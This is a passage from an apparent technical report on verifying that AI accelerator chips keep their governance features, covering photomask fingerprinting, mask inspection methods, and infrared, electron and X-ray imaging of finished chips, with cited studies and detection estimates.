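Another IBM patent, *Secure wafer inspection and identification* (Lie, Leobandung and colleagues, 2021), addresses the possibility that the factory swaps the wafer after an inspection. It proposes placing reference marks on every layer and measuring their sizes and their misalignment with the layer below, which vary slightly from wafer to wafer. Inspectors measure the marks when they check one layer, and again after the factory has added the next, to confirm that they have the same wafer. This identifies the wafer, not the mask, but inspectors who sample half-finished wafers could use it to follow one wafer through production and look for an altered mask at each stage.

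### Flaws that every die inherits

Every mask also has accidental flaws. A line may be slightly too wide or a hole slightly out of place, and the scanner repeats the error on every die. If these flaws differ enough between two masks made from the same data, they could identify the mask that printed a chip. A factory could not reproduce them from the mask data alone.

Two patent documents suggest looking for such flaws through a chip's memory. Each bit of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on a processor, tends to start up as a one or a zero depending on minute differences between its transistors. *Identifying integrated circuit origin using tooling signature* (2018), a patent from the chipmaker Microsemi, reports an experiment on 30 programmable chips with about 1.1 million bits each. The mask had room for six dies, and Microsemi knew which position each chip came from. It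 compared the start-up values of every pair of chips by their correlation, where zero means no relation and one means a perfect match. The average was 0.00053 for the 73 pairs from the same position and 0.00004 for the other 362 pairs. Microsemi put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.1%.

That is probably too confident, because each chip appears in 29 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The effect is also much too small to identify a single pair, since the correlations within each group varied by about 0.0012. Comparing a chip with the average of 100 reference chips should make the signal about ten times stronger, or roughly four times this variation. If the correlation is similar on newer chips, it would also help that an accelerator with 50 megabytes of SRAM has over 300 times as many bits.

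A more serious problem is that Microsemi compared positions on one mask rather than two masks of the same design. Chips from one position also share the scanner's optical errors at that point and the same neighbouring patterns. A second mask of the same design would reproduce both in the same scanner. The factory may also leave common traces. In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues used measurement circuits on finished chips to look for a factory signature. A test for the mask would have to separate its effects from these other influences.

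In the IBM patent application *Mask Fingerprint Using Mask Sensitive Circuit*, Leobandung and Wu (2022) add a physical check. They would select memory bits that start up the same way at least 80% of the time, then measure the transistors of those bits on a sample wafer to see whether their dimensions explain the preference. Inspectors would also compare the sample wafer with the design. A later chip would pass if, for instance, 75% of its selected bits matched. The thresholds are illustrative, and the application contains no measurements. Some of the bias may come from the surrounding layout, in which case a duplicate mask would produce the same fingerprint. The start-up values mostly reflect the masks for the transistors and the lowest wiring, so a changed mask for an upper wiring layer could disable a governance feature without affecting them.

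Lithography engineers have measured mask flaws more directly, usually to improve printing. Severi, Lorusso and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Analyzing Contact Hole Variations in EUV Lithography*, printed 24-nanometre holes with an EUV scanner and measured the same 202 holes in 144 places on a wafer. Random effects in printing accounted for 2.6 nanometres of variation in hole size, and the mask for 1.7 (both at three standard deviations). Of the two, only the mask's contribution stays the same from one exposure to the next.

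These figures allow a rough estimate of how well one die could identify its mask. Once the microscope's systematic errors are removed, the mask accounts for about 29% of the variance in hole size. The hole sizes on a single die should therefore correlate at about 0.54 (the square root of 0.29) with a perfect record of the mask's flaws. For a different mask with unrelated flaws, the correlation would be around zero, give or take 0.07 for 202 holes or 0.02 for 2,000. A few thousand holes would clearly separate the two cases. If the variation unique to each mask were only half as large, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.30, which would still be enough.

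However, Severi and colleagues used only one mask, and they measured holes in the light-sensitive coating before etching. Some of the mask's apparent contribution may come from optical effects near the edge of the test pattern, which a copy of the mask would also produce. Etching, filling the holes with metal and stripping the chip for inspection would all add errors. The estimate makes the idea worth testing, but the relevant experiment would compare finished chips made with two masks written from the same file.

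Line edges carry a similar fingerprint. In *Correlation method for the measure of mask-induced line-edge roughness*, Naulleau exposed the same line on an EUV mask three times with a research tool at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The bumps along the printed edges had an average correlation between exposures of 61% under one kind of illumination and 35% under another. Naulleau attributed most of the shared roughness to the mask's reflective coating. This could make copying much harder, because the coating is already on the mask blank before anyone writes the pattern. But the fingerprint would depend on the factory's scanner settings, so a reference would have to use the same ones. *Modeling the transfer of line edge roughness from an EUV mask* (Gallatin and Naulleau, 2011) indicates that roughness from the mask can look just like roughness from the coating on the wafer, so recognising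 the shared part also takes repeated exposures or a record of the mask.

Position errors on a mask may also serve as a fingerprint. Van Haren, Steinert and colleagues (2022), in *Direct correlation between mask registration and on-wafer measurements*, measured where features lay on a mask and then on the wafer. The two sets of measurements agreed even for single circuit features, whose errors were only about half a nanometre. They also found stripes caused by the way the mask writer had drawn the pattern. If a writer leaves similar stripes on every plate, the stripes would identify the machine rather than the plate. Scanners also correct some position errors, so a fingerprint would have to rely on what remains. In Semiconductor Digest's *Overlay error components in double-patterning lithography*, flaws in two masks caused 40–50% of the misalignment between their patterns, or about 35% after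 simulated scanner corrections.

A register could take the fingerprint from the plate or from the first wafers it prints. Lyons, Wallow and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reticle local CD uniformity correlation*, compared the two approaches for the holes in memory chips, using electron microscope images of the mask and of 117 dies. Measuring the plate would be better for a verifier, who would not have to rely on the factory's claim about which plate printed the wafers.

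### A register for one accelerator

Suppose an accelerator's main die needs 80 masks and the factory keeps two copies of each. Its register would have 241 entries:

| Entry | Number | What a match shows |
|---|---:|---|
| Hash of the layout | 1 | This is the file the reviewers approved |
| Hash of the mask data | 80 | This is the file approved for that mask |
| Plate record, with serial number, mask data hash and measured flaws | 160 | This is a plate that inspectors have compared with its mask data |

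Each copy has its own plate record, which might list the sizes of 2,000 holes or similar features at places the verifier chose and kept secret.

Suppose an inspector wants to check which copy of mask 31 was used to make a finished die. This mask prints some of the holes that connect the governance feature to the wiring above. According to the factory's log, copy B printed that layer. A laboratory removes the layers above, measures the 2,000 holes, and compares them with the records for both copies. If the log is right, the measurements should have a correlation of about 0.54 with copy B's record and close to zero with copy A's, based on the estimate from Severi and colleagues' figures. If the results were reversed, the factory would have used a registered plate but logged the wrong copy.

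If neither copy matched, the factory might have used an unregistered plate, or its processing might have erased the fingerprint. The laboratory could tell which only if it had already tested the method on dies known to come from copies A and B. Multi-patterning would complicate the measurement, because neighbouring holes may come from different masks. SMIC's finest layers would be harder still to measure, because the lines the mask prints do not survive on the chip.

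A factory might try to forge the fingerprint by measuring all 2,000 holes on the registered plate and adjusting the same holes on a second one. The mask writer would add new errors of its own, but if these were as large as the errors being copied, the forged plate would still reach a correlation of about 0.47, which is close to 0.54. It is therefore important to keep secret which holes were chosen, because a factory that didn't know would have to measure and adjust billions of them.

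A match for mask 31 applies only to that mask. The laboratory could check other masks on the same die as it worked down through the layers, though this would take longer and destroy the chip. A match also would not rule out a later change to the plate. Mask shops have repair tools that can add or remove small parts of a pattern, and an altered plate would keep nearly all its original flaws. Even after a match, the laboratory would therefore have to compare the connections around the governance feature with the approved layout.

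## What inspecting a mask can show

Mask shops and chip factories already own machines that search whole masks for flaws a few tens of nanometres wide. Disconnecting a governance feature would usually take a larger change, such as a missing hole or a cut line, so these machines should be able to detect it. But they only report differences from a reference, so the verifier has to be sure the reference comes from the approved design.

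### Comparing dies, or comparing with the design

Inspection machines take pictures of the mask and compare them with a reference. Lasertec (2026), a Japanese maker of these machines, defines the main methods by the reference they use. Die-to-die inspection compares neighbouring dies on the same mask and treats any difference as a defect. Die-to-database inspection compares the mask with its design data. Single-die inspection looks for defects within one die without any outside reference.

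Die-to-die inspection works because an accidental flaw rarely occurs in the same place on two dies. It would normally miss a deliberate change, which would be on every die. It would, however, reveal a change if a factory put the approved design in one half of a plate and an altered copy in the other. But a mask for one of the largest accelerators carries only one die, so there is no second die to compare it with. Lasertec's engineers call the database method essential for sensitive masks of this kind (Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues (2023), in *Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography*).

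Only die-to-database inspection can test a mask against an approved design. The inspection machine's software uses the mask data to predict the image that the machine's optics would produce, then compares this prediction with the real image. According to Todoroki and colleagues, this is also more sensitive than comparing two dies, because the predicted image has none of the random roughness of a real mask.

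Predicting the image is becoming harder. Advanced masks increasingly use curved shapes, which the software has to approximate with polygons with many corners, and Lasertec has added graphics processors to its machines to keep up. Some newer EUV masks also shift the phase of the light, which makes the image harder to model. *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (Min, Sung and colleagues, 2024) uses machine learning to improve the prediction.

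A verifier would have to trust all this software, which the mask shop normally operates. The verifier could test it by bringing a plate with alterations in secret places and checking whether the machine reports them all.

### What the machines can see, and how fast

Most mask inspection uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, with wavelengths of roughly 190 to 270 nanometres. The main makers of inspection machines in the published material are Lasertec and the American company KLA. KLA's Teron 640e can inspect advanced EUV masks by either the die-to-die or the die-to-database method (*Reticle Manufacturing*). Lasertec's *Mask Inspection System* describes the MATRICS X8ULTRA, which covers masks for the 7, 5 and 3 nm generations and has a pixel size of 45 nanometres. *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* (Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, 2019) reports that it can detect 40-nanometre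 flaws in the light-absorbing layer of a 7 nm EUV mask. These are sizes on the mask, where features are four times as large as on the chip.

DUV light resolves the finest patterns poorly. Miyai and colleagues, who work for Lasertec, used a DUV machine and an EUV machine to photograph a 32-nanometre flaw in a pattern of 75-nanometre lines. The lines and the flaw were visible only in the EUV picture. An older paper, *Applicability of e-beam mask inspection to EUV mask production*, warned that resolution matters most for die-to-database inspection, so DUV machines might be unable to inspect EUV masks with a single die. Masks for a large accelerator have a single die. KLA's product range suggests that DUV inspection has remained usable for longer than that warning implied, but EUV light would give a verifier more margin.

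Lasertec released the first machine for inspecting patterned masks with EUV light, the ACTIS A150, in 2019. Its images show flaws smaller than 20 nanometres at the edge of an 80-nanometre hole. In simulation, these flaws change the size of the printed hole by slightly less than the 10% that the industry aims to catch. A cheat who removed the hole altogether would make a far larger change. Min and colleagues found that EUV light improved the resolution of their test patterns 4.7-fold over DUV.

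Electron beams should give the highest resolution, but a single-beam machine takes too long to inspect a whole mask. KLA has built a machine that uses several electron columns at once and compares the mask with its design data. Rohilla, Aupperle and colleagues report in *Multi-column e-beam inspection system for advanced EUV reticles* (2023) that KLA had shipped several of these machines to leading mask shops by late 2023. They say the machine overcomes the speed problem, but their summary doesn't give an inspection time per mask.

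Published inspection times are mostly for older generations. Lasertec's newest machine for chips of 90 nm and above needs as little as 22 minutes per mask. For a machine that covers generations down to 28 nm, Lasertec's *Mask Inspection System* lists a scan time of 38 minutes for a 100 by 100 millimetre area, which works out at about 52 minutes for a full-size pattern. That machine uses only the die-to-die and single-die methods. For EUV inspection, KLA-Tencor (2013), now KLA, was aiming for two to five hours per mask with a machine still in development. Lasertec's A150 may be faster or slower. Lasertec (2025) says that the A150's successor for chip factories, the A200HiT, is three times as fast.

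At 52 minutes per mask, one machine running without a break would take about three days to inspect a set of 80 masks. At two to five hours per mask, it would take one to two and a half weeks. The time for an advanced set would probably fall between these estimates, because many of its masks carry coarse patterns that do not need the slowest machine. A verifier could reasonably inspect every mask once, when the set is new, but repeating the whole inspection every month would use a lot of expensive machine time.

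### Checking a mask after delivery

Masks are easiest to inspect at the mask shop, before the pellicle goes on. Masks that transmit light are not much harder to inspect later. KLA sells DUV machines that can inspect them with or without a pellicle. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so all its masks should transmit light.

An EUV mask is a mirror made of many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, with the absorbing pattern on top. DUV light does not penetrate far into the mirror, so a DUV inspection machine can miss a buried bump that spoils the printed pattern. Miyai and colleagues show one such bump, 200 nanometres wide and 2 nanometres high, that is clearly visible in EUV light but invisible in DUV. These bumps are normally accidents in making the mask blank. In principle, someone could create one deliberately to break a connection while leaving the absorbing pattern correct. Putting the bump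 in the right place would be difficult, but the possibility is a reason to inspect the most important masks with EUV light.

A pellicle on an EUV mask limits the choice of machine further. The silicon films that Miyai and colleagues describe are less than 50 nanometres thick and block DUV light. Visible light gets through but gives too blurred a picture. EUV light works, but the film absorbs some of it and heats up, which limits the light's brightness and therefore the machine's performance. An inspector with only a DUV machine would have to ask the factory to remove the pellicle, and the factory might then have to clean the mask and fit a new pellicle.

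Chip factories also tend to use their inspection machines to look for dirt and damage on masks that have already passed inspection at the mask shop. KLA lists die-to-database inspection for its mask-shop machines, but only single-die and multi-die methods for the factory versions. An inspector using a factory's equipment might therefore be unable to compare a mask with the approved design.

Lasertec's X8ULTRA has a mode that saves a picture of the whole mask at the first inspection and uses it as the reference for later ones. Inspectors could watch a mask pass a die-to-database inspection at the mask shop, take a picture of it, and check the mask against this picture whenever they visited the factory. They would not need to bring the mask data, and the comparison should reveal any repair or alteration since the first inspection. They would have to protect the picture from theft and tampering.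 The X8ULTRA also cannot do this for EUV masks with a pellicle.

Factories can also check a mask by exposing a wafer with it and looking for flaws that repeat from one exposure to the next, which KLA calls a print check. A deliberate change would repeat too, but it might look like normal circuitry. To recognise it, inspectors would need to compare the wafer with a picture of one printed with a mask they had already verified, or with the pattern predicted from the approved layout.

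### From approved layout to verdict

Suppose an inspector wants to check a mask that prints the holes connecting the governance feature to the wiring above it. The inspector has the approved layout, the mask data from the factory, and access to the mask.

An inspector first has to work out what the mask data should contain, because software changes the designer's layout to produce it. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) lists several of these changes besides optical proximity correction. The software may derive some mask layers by combining layers that the designer drew. It also puts small bars next to the main shapes, adds barcodes and mask identifiers, and breaks everything up into simple polygons. The resulting file is often several times as large as the layout. If the factory uses multi-patterning, the inspector also has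 to know which holes belong on which mask.

Nobody outside the factory can easily repeat the corrections. Shao, Peng and colleagues, some of them at the Taiwanese foundry UMC, explain in *From IC Layout to Die Photo* (2020) that engineers usually build a correction model for one process condition, using measurements of a limited number of test patterns. If the condition changes, the model may no longer be reliable. A verifier would therefore need the factory's current model, and probably a new one whenever the factory adjusted its process.

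Next, the inspection machine predicts an image of the mask and compares it with the actual image. The prediction requires a model of the machine's optics and of how the mask shop's process rounds the corners of shapes, but not the factory's correction model. The verifier therefore mainly has to trust the machine's maker and whoever set it up.

Comparing a mask with the factory's own mask data will mostly find defects, because that data already includes any corrections and circuit changes. To judge those, the inspector also has to simulate what the mask would print and compare the result with the approved layout.

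The inspector can then sort the differences by what they do to the printed circuit:

| Difference | Typical appearance | Effect on the printed circuit | What the inspector would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | The mask departs from its own data, usually in one place | None, or a flaw on every die | Accept, or require a repair or a new mask |
| Legitimate correction | Shifted edges and small added bars, with similar treatment wherever the surroundings are similar | Brings the print closer to the layout | Accept |
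| Changed circuitry | A line or hole appears, disappears or joins another | Adds or removes a connection | Reject, unless reviewers have approved a revision |

The categories can overlap. An accidental defect that removes a hole has the same effect as sabotage, and the picture will not show which it was. In either case the factory should not use the mask until someone has repaired it, so the inspector does not have to decide.

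The simulation can take a great deal of computing. Shao and colleagues report that one commercial program took about 34 seconds on one computer to simulate a patch of 4 by 1.7 micrometres. At that speed, a full exposure field would take about 136 years per mask on one computer, or five days on 10,000 computers. Factories have to simulate much faster than this to correct their designs at all, and the neural network that Shao and colleagues developed is also much faster. Still, the verifier would need substantial computing power or access to the factory's.

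Simulating the print also requires a model of the factory's process. A factory that wanted to hide a broken connection could supply a model that predicts the connection will print normally. The other parties could test the model by having the factory print patterns they chose and measuring the results with their own microscope. They could also train their own model on layouts paired with electron microscope pictures of the printed wafers, the kind of data Shao and colleagues used. The factory would then have to provide wafers, but not its correction software.

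An independent model would not have to be very accurate to catch most changes. If the layout has a hole where the mask has none, no plausible correction explains the difference. Small changes are harder to judge. A cheat might shrink a hole until it just failed to print and claim that the shrinkage was a correction. Only an accurate model or a test wafer could show whether the hole would print. This is also risky for the cheat, because a hole that barely fails to print would probably still open on some chips and leave the governance feature working there.

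### What one layer leaves out

A wiring mask shows where the lines run, and a hole mask shows where lines on different levels meet, but neither shows what the connections are for. A short line could carry a signal that switches the governance feature on, or it could carry part of an unrelated calculation. To find out, an engineer would have to follow the line through the masks above and below it until it reached transistors.

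Even a layer near the transistors can be ambiguous when viewed alone. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that some building blocks looked the same in pictures of a single layer but had different logical functions, such as one that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. Judging a governance feature therefore requires the masks for its transistors, for the holes and wiring that connect them, and for the route from the feature to the circuits it controls.

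Inspection is much easier if reviewers have already studied the approved layout. Inspectors then only have to confirm that each mask matches it, not work out what the circuits do. If they found an unregistered mask, they could start by comparing it with the registered mask for the same layer. A mask that matched except for a few shapes would suggest a revision or a partial replacement, while one that looked entirely different would probably belong to another product. Inspectors would then need more masks from that product's set to tell whether it was an AI accelerator.

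Al Shaikh and colleagues point out that a factory could also weaken a chip by changing the dose of dopants (the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties) or the thickness of an insulating layer. Neither change would appear on any mask. Disabling only the governance feature this way would be difficult, because changing the dose affects every transistor that the same mask exposes.

Anyone who can read a full mask set can reconstruct the chip's layout, and from that its circuits. The masks also show a lot about how the factory corrects its patterns. An inspection thorough enough to judge the governance feature would therefore expose the trade secrets of both the designer and the factory to whoever saw the images.

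### Pattern density as a warning sign

Al Shaikh and colleagues propose checking for added circuitry using data that mask making already produces, which would reveal much less of the design. Their main measure is pattern density, the number and width of the features in a given area of the mask. Adding a circuit to an empty part of the layout would raise the density there. It might also affect the electron dose, the size of the corrected file, and the correction software's run time.

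They also suggest checking the mask writer's shot time, the time for which the electron beam exposes each shape. They give the formula

T = T<sub>0</sub> / (1 + 2αη)

where T<sub>0</sub> is the shot time at zero density and α is the pattern density. The paper does not define η, which in electron-beam lithography usually stands for the strength of the exposure from scattered electrons relative to the direct beam. Denser areas receive more scattered electrons, so each shot can be shorter. If η were 0.5, raising the density from 30% to 31% would shorten the shots by about 0.8%.

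Al Shaikh and colleagues argue for these checks by deduction and report no measurements. There appears to be no published test on real masks, so nobody knows how often the method would miss an added circuit or raise a false alarm. Newer mask writers have hundreds of thousands of beams and take the same time for any pattern, so the writing time would probably reveal nothing on the most advanced masks.

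The proposal is also better at detecting added circuits than disabled ones. If a mask writer recorded the density of each 0.1-millimetre-wide square of the mask, removing one 80-nanometre hole would change the density of its square by less than one part in a million. Removing the whole governance feature would have a larger effect, but the factory could fill the gap with meaningless shapes of the same density. The method would be better at recognising a mask for a completely different chip, because its density would differ from the registered mask's in most places. A mask shop could share a coarse density map of each mask it wrote without disclosing the circuits, and the verifier could check the map against the register.

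## Experiments that compare finished chips with their layouts

Every mask leaves its pattern on the chips it prints, so a laboratory can test a mask set indirectly by photographing a finished chip and comparing the pictures with the approved layout. Inspectors could take the chip from a data centre years after production, without entering the factory or handling the masks. The pictures would also show what the factory printed, which inspecting the declared masks cannot establish.

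The hard part of the comparison is imaging the chip, because its layers are stacked and the most detailed imaging methods destroy it.

### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in May 2023. They wanted to know how efficiently a laboratory could detect changes that a malicious factory had made, and whether smaller circuits made detection harder.

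Moos had designed the chips as part of a doctorate and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, so the team had both the chips and the layout files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, nobody could add circuits to the finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the layout was changed. The colleagues who searched for the changes, known as the blue team, did not know what Moos had changed or where.

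The logic on chips like these consists of standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation. Filler cells, which do nothing, fill the gaps between them. Moos made ten changes to each layout. According to Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the record of the published data, four of the ten involved filler cells and made the chip appear to have a working cell where the layout had none. The other six swapped one working cell for another of the same size. Across all the layouts, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

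The blue team photographed the chips from the back. The transistors lie beneath the wiring, so a laboratory can reach them by removing silicon from that side, without stripping off the wiring layers one by one. The team milled the silicon, etched it with choline hydroxide, and scanned the exposed surface with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65 nm chip combines 4,225 images.

The software then had to align the layout with the picture. The picture was mirrored because it showed the chip from behind, and small errors in joining the images had turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, so the software flipped and stretched the coordinates to match. Then it cut out a small picture of every cell. To find added cells, it looked for the bright spots of metal contacts in places where the layout had filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture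 of the same cell type.

Puschner and colleagues report these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

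The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The university reported 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells on the three chips with larger features. The researchers' table lists 157 false alarms among 1.9 million cells on those three chips and 517 on all four, so the university probably quoted the total for all four.

Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips to help.

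A verifier looking for an altered mask could also check a second die. A real change would appear on both dies, while dust would hardly ever land on the same cell twice. On the 28 nm chip, the software wrongly flagged 360 cells, about one in 4,000. If those errors were random, probably none would recur on another die, and the laboratory would only have to photograph those 360 places on it. Errors with a systematic cause, such as two types of cell that look alike, would recur.

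The published data also suggest that this kind of check can be done without revealing much of a design. Puschner and colleagues released only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, leaving out the wiring and the cells' contents. Other researchers have since used those files to look for the same changes. An inspector could probably work from a similar extract if someone the parties trusted had derived it from the approved layout.

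### The same images three years later

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images in 2026 with a different method. Their software records only where each cell's contacts are. It builds a reference for each type of cell from 50 examples, which removes most of the noise. It then checks whether each cell fits another type better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dirt tends to make a cell fit every type worse, so dirt is less likely to trigger a false alarm.

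This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study missed. The retest did not include the 16 added cells. False alarms among replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright blemishes in the images as contacts. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

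The microscope images therefore contained enough detail to reveal the three changes that the first software missed. That is encouraging, but the test was small. A method that found six out of six changes at 28 nm could still miss up to 39% of such changes, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 24 out of 24, the figure is 12%. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the original study, so the test was probably not blind.

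Dorschel and colleagues found that designers can avoid the cells that look alike in such images with almost no increase in area or loss of speed. An agreement could make avoiding these cells a condition for approving a layout.

Both studies cover only the bottom of the chip, where the transistors and their contacts are. A minority of the 70 to 90 masks in an advanced set print those layers. To check the rest, a laboratory would have to strip and photograph the wiring layer by layer, which neither study did. The figure of 37 out of 40 is therefore not a detection rate for altered masks in general.

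### Altered circuits and absent ones

Finding ten changed cells among a million is hard, and it resembles the search for a partial replacement. An inspector might have an easier job if the factory had used a complete second mask set to print chips without the governance feature. A whole block of circuitry would be missing from a known place, and the image would only need to be sharp enough to show that block, which is far larger than a transistor.

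How much larger depends on the feature. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At 100 million, a governance feature with a million transistors would cover 0.01 square millimetres, or a square 100 micrometres on a side. One with 10,000 transistors would cover a square 10 micrometres on a side.

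Infrared light can show things of this size without harming the chip. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which an ordinary digital camera can still detect to some extent. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from a camera, lit the back of the chip with infrared lamps, and photographed the light that the lowest metal layers reflected. The chip can stay on its circuit board while it is photographed.

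The sharpest picture has a resolution of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, which is close to the limit for that light. Single logic cells are too small to make out, but the pictures clearly show blocks of memory, input and output circuits, and areas of logic whose texture varies with the density of the wiring. Huang estimates that even on a chip made with a process below 10 nm, an inspector could measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns.

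At this resolution, the million-transistor feature would be about 90 pixels wide and easy to see. The feature with 10,000 transistors would be 9 pixels wide, and an inspector might confuse it with its surroundings. The method is also quick, because a 24-megapixel camera would need only about 30 pictures to cover an 850-square-millimetre accelerator die, and Huang's exposures took several seconds each.

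An inspector would not need the layout either, because a picture of a chip that a laboratory had already examined in detail could serve as the reference. That picture would disclose little more than the general arrangement of the blocks. If the factory's designers had removed the governance feature and rearranged the other circuits to use the space, a picture of the inspected chip would differ from the reference in many places.

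Infrared inspection requires the back of the chip to be bare. Many packages leave it exposed, including a common type for large processors, though an inspector would have to remove the cooler. Chips made with the newest manufacturing processes may be harder to inspect. Intel's 18A, for example, puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, where it would block the view.

Huang presents example pictures but no blind test, so nobody knows how reliably an inspector would notice a missing block. A picture of the right block in the right place would also not prove that the block works. Baker and colleagues warn in the RAND paper that the security circuit could be a decoy. At this scale, a decoy and a working circuit could look the same.

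Huang proposes to address this weakness by combining the pictures with a self-test, in which the chip would have to correctly answer questions about its own circuits. A dishonest manufacturer would have to add circuitry to fake the answers, and if the test were well designed, the addition would be large enough to show up in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that on a 28 nm chip, a test that keeps track of only a few bits would force a fake to take up several square micrometres. Smaller processes would need more elaborate tests, because the same fake would take up less room. Nobody appears to have tried this on an accelerator.

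### What X-rays add

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show the wiring layers as well as the transistors. A laboratory takes X-ray pictures from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan. Three research groups have recently published results from imaging chips this way, with very different compromises between sharpness and speed.

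The Paul Scherrer Institute team produced the sharpest image, with a resolution of 4 nanometres, at the Swiss Light Source, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The team used ptychography, which involves moving the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and computing the image from the way the X-rays scatter. They cut the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres wide, from a commercial chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though an accelerator upgrade could in theory reduce this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

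In earlier work at the same facility, researchers imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm without cutting out a piece. They compared the result with the layout files for the chip's photomasks, which is close to what a verifier would want to do.

*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution of 50 nanometres, obtained in minutes at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The team tilted the axis of rotation by 20 degrees so that the X-rays never cross the full width of the flat chip, which would block most of the beam. Judging by the number of pixels in the detector, each image can cover up to about 43 by 32 micrometres.

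Both of these machines need an accelerator the size of a large building. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead used a converted electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit and form an image magnified about 25,000 times on a detector 256 millimetres away.

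Researchers imaged a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The scan took just over 10 hours with a new detector, compared with about 240 hours for the same region with the previous one. By their analysis, a two-hour scan would have given a comparable image. The method damages the chip, because they had to thin it until only six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon remained.

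The last column of this table extends each method's speed to one square millimetre. An accelerator die can be 850 times as large.

| Method | Finest detail | Sample and time | Time per mm² at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera (Huang) | About 1 µm | Several seconds per picture | Seconds |
| Electron microscope, bottom layer only (Puschner and colleagues) | Single cells at 28 nm | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 37 hours |
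| X-ray microscope at Argonne (Nikitin and colleagues) | 50 nm | Up to 43 × 32 µm in minutes | At least 12 hours |
| Laboratory X-ray machine (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | 1,200 µm³ in 10 hours | About 3 years |
| X-ray ptychography (Paul Scherrer Institute) | 4 nm | Piece under 5 µm wide in 40 hours | More than 200 years |

None of the X-ray methods can search a whole accelerator for a tiny alteration. The Swiss group acknowledges in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. The group hopes to speed up the scans by using the regular, layered structure of chips.

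X-rays are more useful for a closer look at one place. Suppose an infrared picture shows a block where the governance feature should be, and the inspector wants to know whether it is connected to the rest of the chip. A million-transistor feature would fit into about eight of Argonne's images, not counting overlaps. At 50 nanometres, the images would show the coarser wiring above the block, but probably not the finest lines on a 7 nm chip. The Swiss method could then examine a few critical connections, if the laboratory is willing to cut up the chip.

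Researchers spend a good part of their time at such machines finding the right place to scan. Argonne has tried giving that job to an AI agent. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that researchers gave the agent its task in plain language, and that it used live X-ray images to decide where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip.

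The best X-ray machines are sharper than necessary for detecting a missing block. Fonseca and colleagues note that commercial X-ray scanners have resolutions of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which should be enough for a block 100 micrometres wide. These scanners might be a good substitute for infrared on chips whose backs are covered with metal.

### From thousands of transistors to tens of billions

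Arms control experts have faced a smaller version of this problem. Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads need an instrument that measures radiation and gives a yes or no answer without revealing secrets about the warhead. Both countries have to trust the instrument's processor. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody designing it then could have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections. It also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, so each side can check every one.

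A person who checked one transistor per second would finish a 6502 in a little over an hour. An 850-square-millimetre accelerator die with 100 million transistors per square millimetre has 85 billion transistors, which would take the same person about 2,700 years. Software has to do the comparison, so the parties have to trust the software and deal with its mistakes. At the first study's false-alarm rate for its 28 nm chip, a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Checking the flagged places on a second die would leave about 60 false alarms, but only if the errors were random.

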